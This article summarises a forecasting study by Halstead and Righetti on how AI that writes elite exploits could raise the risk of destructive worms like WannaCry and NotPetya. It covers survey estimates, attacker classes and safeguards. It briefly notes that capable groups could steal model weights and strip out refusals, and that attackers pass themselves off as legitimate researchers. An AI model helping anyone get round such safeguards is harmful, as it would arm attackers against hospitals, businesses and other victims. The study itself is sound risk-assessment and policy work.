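The study covers worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did. It leaves out espionage, physical sabotage and worms that change their own code as they spread. Scientific American has reported on a laboratory prototype of an AI-powered worm that can learn, which the model would not cover.

Halstead and Righetti compared two scenarios. In the baseline, AI improves no further. In the other, a study at the end of 2025 finds that the best AI models enable 25 per cent of lone professionals (class TA2) to find vulnerabilities and write elite exploits after three months of full-time work. The developer has also published the model's weights without safeguards.

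There are an estimated 10,000 to 100,000 lone professionals, so 2,500 to 25,000 people would gain an ability now held mainly by leading states and spyware companies. The forecast covers what would happen in that case, but not how likely it is or when it might happen.

### How the model works

The calculation has three steps:

1. For each class of attacker, multiply capability by willingness. Capability is the chance that an attacker in the class could build such a worm within a year. Willingness is the chance that at least one of them would launch it if able. The product, *p*, is the chance of an attack from that class.
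2. Work out the chance of an attack from any class, which is 1 − ∏(1 − *p*). Each (1 − *p*) is the chance that one class does not attack, and the symbol ∏ means that these chances are multiplied together.
3. Multiply the result by the damage an attack would do. This gives the expected loss, the average over many imagined years.

Suppose there are only three classes, their chances of attacking this year are 1, 2 and 5 per cent, and an attack would cost $10 billion. The chance that none attacks is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 92.2 per cent. The chance of an attack is therefore 7.8 per cent, and the expected loss is $0.78 billion.

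If AI raises the first class's chance from 1 to 15 per cent, the overall chance of an attack in a given year rises to 20.9 per cent. The expected annual loss rises by about $1.3 billion, to $2.09 billion. In most years there would be no attack, but in roughly one year in five the loss would be $10 billion.

The model counts only the first major attack in a year. A first attack might frighten people into improving their security or inspire imitators, and Halstead and Righetti did not try to estimate which effect would be larger.

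### Who answered the survey

Halstead and Righetti ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people and paid them an average of about $700 each. Some were experts on cybersecurity and AI, and others were superforecasters, people with high scores in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

| Wave | Dates | Experts | Superforecasters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | July to August 2025 | 8 | 13 | 21 |
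| Second | December 2025 to January 2026 | 4 | 13 | 17 |

The first wave covered the overall risk and the effect of different safeguards. The estimates of capability and willingness over a full year come from the second wave, so the median "expert" estimates of these are based on four people. The experts were people who were easy to reach, and some had commented on drafts of the study. Respondents could not discuss their answers with each other. Nobody will ever score most of the answers, because they concern a situation that may not arise in the form described.

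### What attackers can do and would do

The table gives median estimates for the baseline, in per cent. Each cell lists Halstead and Righetti first, then the experts, then the superforecasters.

| Class | Could develop an elite exploit | Could do the rest of the work on a worm | At least one would be willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA1, hobbyists | 0 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 1 | 99 / 90 / 99 |
| TA2, lone professionals | 0.1 / 0 / 0.5 | 8 / 0 / 7 | 85 / 85 / 99 |
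| TA3, teams of about ten | 6 / 1 / 25 | 33 / 5 / 50 | 4 / 60 / 90 |
| TA4, states such as North Korea | 33 / 27 / 70 | 100 / 55 / 95 | 4 / 57 / 18 |
| TA5, leading states | 95 / 94 / 95 | 100 / 98 / 99 | 3 / 35 / 5 |

All three groups think the people most willing to release a worm are the least able to build one. AI matters so much in the model because it would give that ability to classes of actors that almost certainly include someone willing to use it.

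The groups agree much less about who is dangerous now. Multiplying the three medians for each class gives only a rough answer, because it leaves out the range of estimates that the study's simulation used.

| Class | Halstead and Righetti | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA1 and TA2 | Under 0.1% | About 0% | Under 0.1% |
| TA3 | 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 11% |
| TA4 | 1.3% | 8% | 12% |
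| TA5 | 2.9% | 32% | 5% |
| Any class | 4% | 38% | 26% |

In their median forecasts, the experts attributed most of the danger to the leading states, while the superforecasters attributed most of it to criminal gangs and second-rank states. This difference matters for policy because a safeguard that stops a gang may not stop Russia.

### How much the risk would rise

Respondents also estimated the overall risk without using the model. The baseline chances below follow from the study's statement that the scenario multiplied the experts' median by 3.5 and the superforecasters' by three.

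| Estimate for 2026 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage, baseline | About 12% | About 5% |
| The same, in the scenario | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, baseline | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, in the scenario | $67 billion | $33 billion |

Between 2009 and 2025, NotPetya was the only cyberattack to reach about $10 billion in damage, a rate of about 6 per cent a year. The superforecasters' baseline forecast was close to this rate, and the experts' was twice as high.

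Respondents' estimates of the total damage from all worms don't match history well. WannaCry and NotPetya together averaged roughly $1 billion a year in damage over the same period, a tenth or less of what respondents expected without any progress in AI. Halstead and Righetti call these baseline totals implausible and give them less weight.

Part of the excess probably comes from estimates of very unlikely disasters. The median respondent in each group gave about a one in a thousand chance that worms would do between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in 2026. That answer alone adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to the expected total. People struggle to distinguish a one in a thousand chance from a one in ten thousand chance, but the choice can change the total by billions of dollars. The threefold to fivefold increase is more reliable than the totals if the same exaggeration affects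 both figures.

The study leaves open whether an added loss of a few billion dollars is acceptable. Existing thresholds differ widely. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, uses a threshold of $1 billion of economic harm, while OpenAI tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion. Both figures refer to the harm done if something goes wrong, so neither is directly comparable with a yearly average.

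### Safeguards and a head start for defenders

The first wave compared open release with two alternatives. In one, the developer keeps the model on its own computers, trains it to refuse requests for exploits and defends it against attempts to get round the refusals. In the other, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three organisations of vetted bug hunters get an unrestricted version four months before the developer publishes the weights.

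The median expert and the median superforecaster thought either policy would reduce the risk of a $10 billion attack. Individual forecasters disagreed widely about how much, and some expected little effect.

Respondents thought refusals would mainly stop hobbyists and lone professionals. Many worried that a capable group would steal the weights, remove the safeguards and sell exploits as a service. Some noted that a company can see suspicious patterns in how customers use its model but will struggle to tell an attacker from a legitimate researcher. The four groups CrowdStrike studied later exploited this difficulty.

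Several respondents doubted that four months would be long enough, because defenders have so much software to check and must decide what to fix first. Others argued that publishing the weights afterwards would cancel much of the benefit. In 2026, most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported still had no known patch after Project Glasswing's slightly longer head start, which gives the first objection some support.

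### When the scenario might arrive

First-wave respondents forecast when AI would reach the level in the scenario. The study's summary gives 2031 for the median expert and 2029 for the median superforecaster, though a later chapter gives 2032 and 2030. Halstead and Righetti write that these forecasts now look conservative. When they began the survey, the best models were good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them, and Mythos Preview changed that within months.

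They did not think the scenario had arrived when they finished the study in mid-2026. No one had publicly released a model of that strength without safeguards, and none of the exploits Anthropic had described met all four conditions for an elite exploit at once. But they could not rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would be enough.

GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview in one test, came close to that description a few months later. Establishing what a quarter of lone professionals could do with the model in three months would take a trial with human hackers, because success in a laboratory test does not show this.

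The late dates suggest that respondents had a weaker kind of AI in mind, though the dates alone do not discredit the damage estimates, which assumed the capability existed. A model that only supplies an exploit would change much less than the agents of 2026, which can also carry out long attacks with little help.

### A base of two attacks and one leak

Halstead and Righetti estimate the yearly chance of a worm that damages data and costs at least $1 billion at about 13 per cent, based on the two that appeared between 2009 and 2025. Two events are too few for a precise estimate, and a standard 95 per cent interval runs from about one attack every 70 years to one every two or three years.

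Even this range is based on treating the attacks as independent, which they were not. Both used exploits from the same leak, and they came within seven weeks of each other. Someone estimating how often such worms occur could reasonably count the two 2017 attacks as a single event.

Halstead and Righetti also base much of the rest of their model on the two attacks. NotPetya is the only precedent for a leading state releasing a destructive worm. One such attack in 26 years is a rate of 4 per cent a year, which they use as the starting point for estimating how willing those states are to release one. They take WannaCry as evidence that North Korea can build a worm but may be unable to write an elite exploit. The survey is only a partial check on this reading of history because respondents received a 16-page version of the study as background, although it left out Halstead and Righetti's own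 probabilities to avoid steering the answers.

### How willing attackers are

For teams of about ten, estimates of willingness range from 4 per cent to 90 per cent. Halstead and Righetti chose the low figure mainly because criminal gangs have shown restraint so far. The high figure may reflect that this class also includes well-resourced terrorist groups, which the threat of prosecution might not deter. No terrorist group is known to have launched a major worm, but it is unclear whether any had the skill to do so.

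There is more agreement about hobbyists and lone professionals. The evidence is the worms that individuals released between 1998 and 2005, and the large number of such people. However, most of those early worms clogged networks or sent spam. Only four of the 17 major worms in Johansmeyer's dataset damaged data on the infected machines, and two of the four were WannaCry and NotPetya. Someone who would release a nuisance worm to show off might not want to destroy hospital records, but only one of up to a million hobbyists would need to want that.

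### A quarter of hackers or a one in four chance

The model probably understates the risk from large classes because it treats everyone in a class as equally able. It therefore does not distinguish between 25 per cent of lone professionals being able to write elite exploits and a 25 per cent chance that all of them can, although these are very different situations.

Suppose there are 10,000 hackers, and one in a thousand would release a worm if able. About ten are willing, so it is almost certain that at least one is. If there is a 25 per cent chance that all of them are able, and otherwise none are, the chance of an attack is about 25 per cent. If instead exactly 2,500 are able, and ability is unrelated to willingness, two or three are likely to be both able and willing, and the chance that at least one is both is about 92 per cent.

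Halstead and Righetti recognise part of this problem. They write that a separate figure for the number of actors in each class might have been better.

### The skills needed after the exploit

Turning an elite exploit into a worm takes further work, and the survey suggests that this work is a substantial barrier. Halstead and Righetti's own median estimate is an 8 per cent chance that a lone professional with a ready-made exploit would be able to do it within a year. The following figures apply the formula to their medians, assuming damage of $10 billion and no change in any other class.

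| What AI gives lone professionals | Chance of an attack in a year | Added expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.2% | None |
| A 25% chance of an elite exploit | 5.8% | $0.16 billion |
| The same, plus all the other skills | 24.6% | $2 billion |

The exploit by itself adds little, and most of the increase appears only if AI also helps with the rest of the worm. The experts' median estimate of a lone professional's chance of doing that work was about zero. On those figures, exploits alone would add almost nothing to the danger from such attackers. Yet the median expert in the first wave thought the scenario would more than triple the chance of a $10 billion attack.

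The two results come from different waves, with different numbers of experts, so they need not agree. The most likely explanation is that respondents expected AI to help with everything. Some said AI would also strengthen gangs and states, and Halstead and Righetti think a model that writes elite exploits would probably write good worms too, because both require general coding skill. If that is right, the 2017 leak is an imperfect guide, because it did not help attackers write the rest of a worm.

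### One damage figure, no defenders and no second attack

The model applies the same range of damage to every attacker. The upper end, $150 billion, comes from a scenario by the insurer Lloyd's. The lower end is $10 billion in one chapter of the study and $1 billion in another. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of the range is about $39 billion with the first figure and $12 billion with the second, so the choice between them alone could change the result about threefold. A lower end of $10 billion would also exclude WannaCry, one of the two attacks the forecast starts from.

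A hobbyist's worm might well do less damage than a leading state's, since even North Korea's worm had serious errors. Some respondents expected the opposite, because unskilled attackers target their attacks poorly and may cause more damage than they intend. The model cannot represent either possibility.

It also assumes that defenders gain nothing from AI, a subject Halstead and Righetti discuss separately. AI speeds up finding flaws and writing both exploits and patches, but it does less to get people to install the patches. They therefore expect more danger in the first two weeks to three months after a stronger model is released. Defenders might begin to benefit after six to twelve months, as companies replace old software with versions that AI has checked before release.

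How long the dangerous period lasts depends on how fast people update. For widely used software, Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that 90 per cent of patches are in place within two weeks to three months. In 2021, owners of Microsoft Exchange email servers had patched only 80 per cent of them within ten days, although they knew that attackers were already exploiting the flaws. These figures count from a patch's release, so delays in writing patches, like those in open-source software in 2026, would lengthen the dangerous period.

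The estimate omits defenders, which makes it too high, at least for the later part of the year. It also omits second and third attacks, which makes it too low unless the first attack prompts people to improve their security. WannaCry prompted many organisations to install the patch, but NotPetya still caused more damage six weeks later.

### Other models of AI cyber risk

Other researchers' models break the risk down further. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates yearly damage for a given type of attack, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the same approach step by step. Both start with the number of attackers and how active each is in a year, then estimate the chance of success at each stage of the attack and the damage from each success.

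The first of these papers also separates three kinds of uplift. Efficacy uplift makes each attack more likely to succeed, volume uplift lets attackers launch more of them, and target uplift lets them attack richer and better defended victims. Suppose 100 gangs each attempt two attacks a year, 5 per cent succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The yearly damage is $10 million. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate, the damage rises to $40 million. If the gangs also switch to richer victims who lose $3 million each, it rises to $120 million.

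This structure avoids two of the problems in the worm model, since it counts attackers separately and includes repeated attacks. It also suits campaigns like the one against the South Korean banks, where AI let an attacker try many targets. However, it requires more uncertain inputs. Halstead and Righetti kept their model simple because, they argued, simple models usually forecast at least as well as complex ones when data are scarce, and readers can see more easily which assumption most affects the result.

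Each of the approaches first estimates the risk without AI, then counts only what AI adds. Each also runs simulations to carry uncertainty through to the final figure, and relies on experts for numbers that nobody has measured. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that this reliance is unavoidable at first, because tests of AI models measure abilities in isolation and the threats have few precedents. It notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses expert judgement to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants.

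According to the same paper, the need for such judgement should shrink as researchers run more uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with AI than without it. One example would be the trial in Halstead and Righetti's scenario, in which hackers spend three months trying to write an elite exploit with AI's help. Its results would replace the survey's guesses about the exploit, but not those about who would use it.
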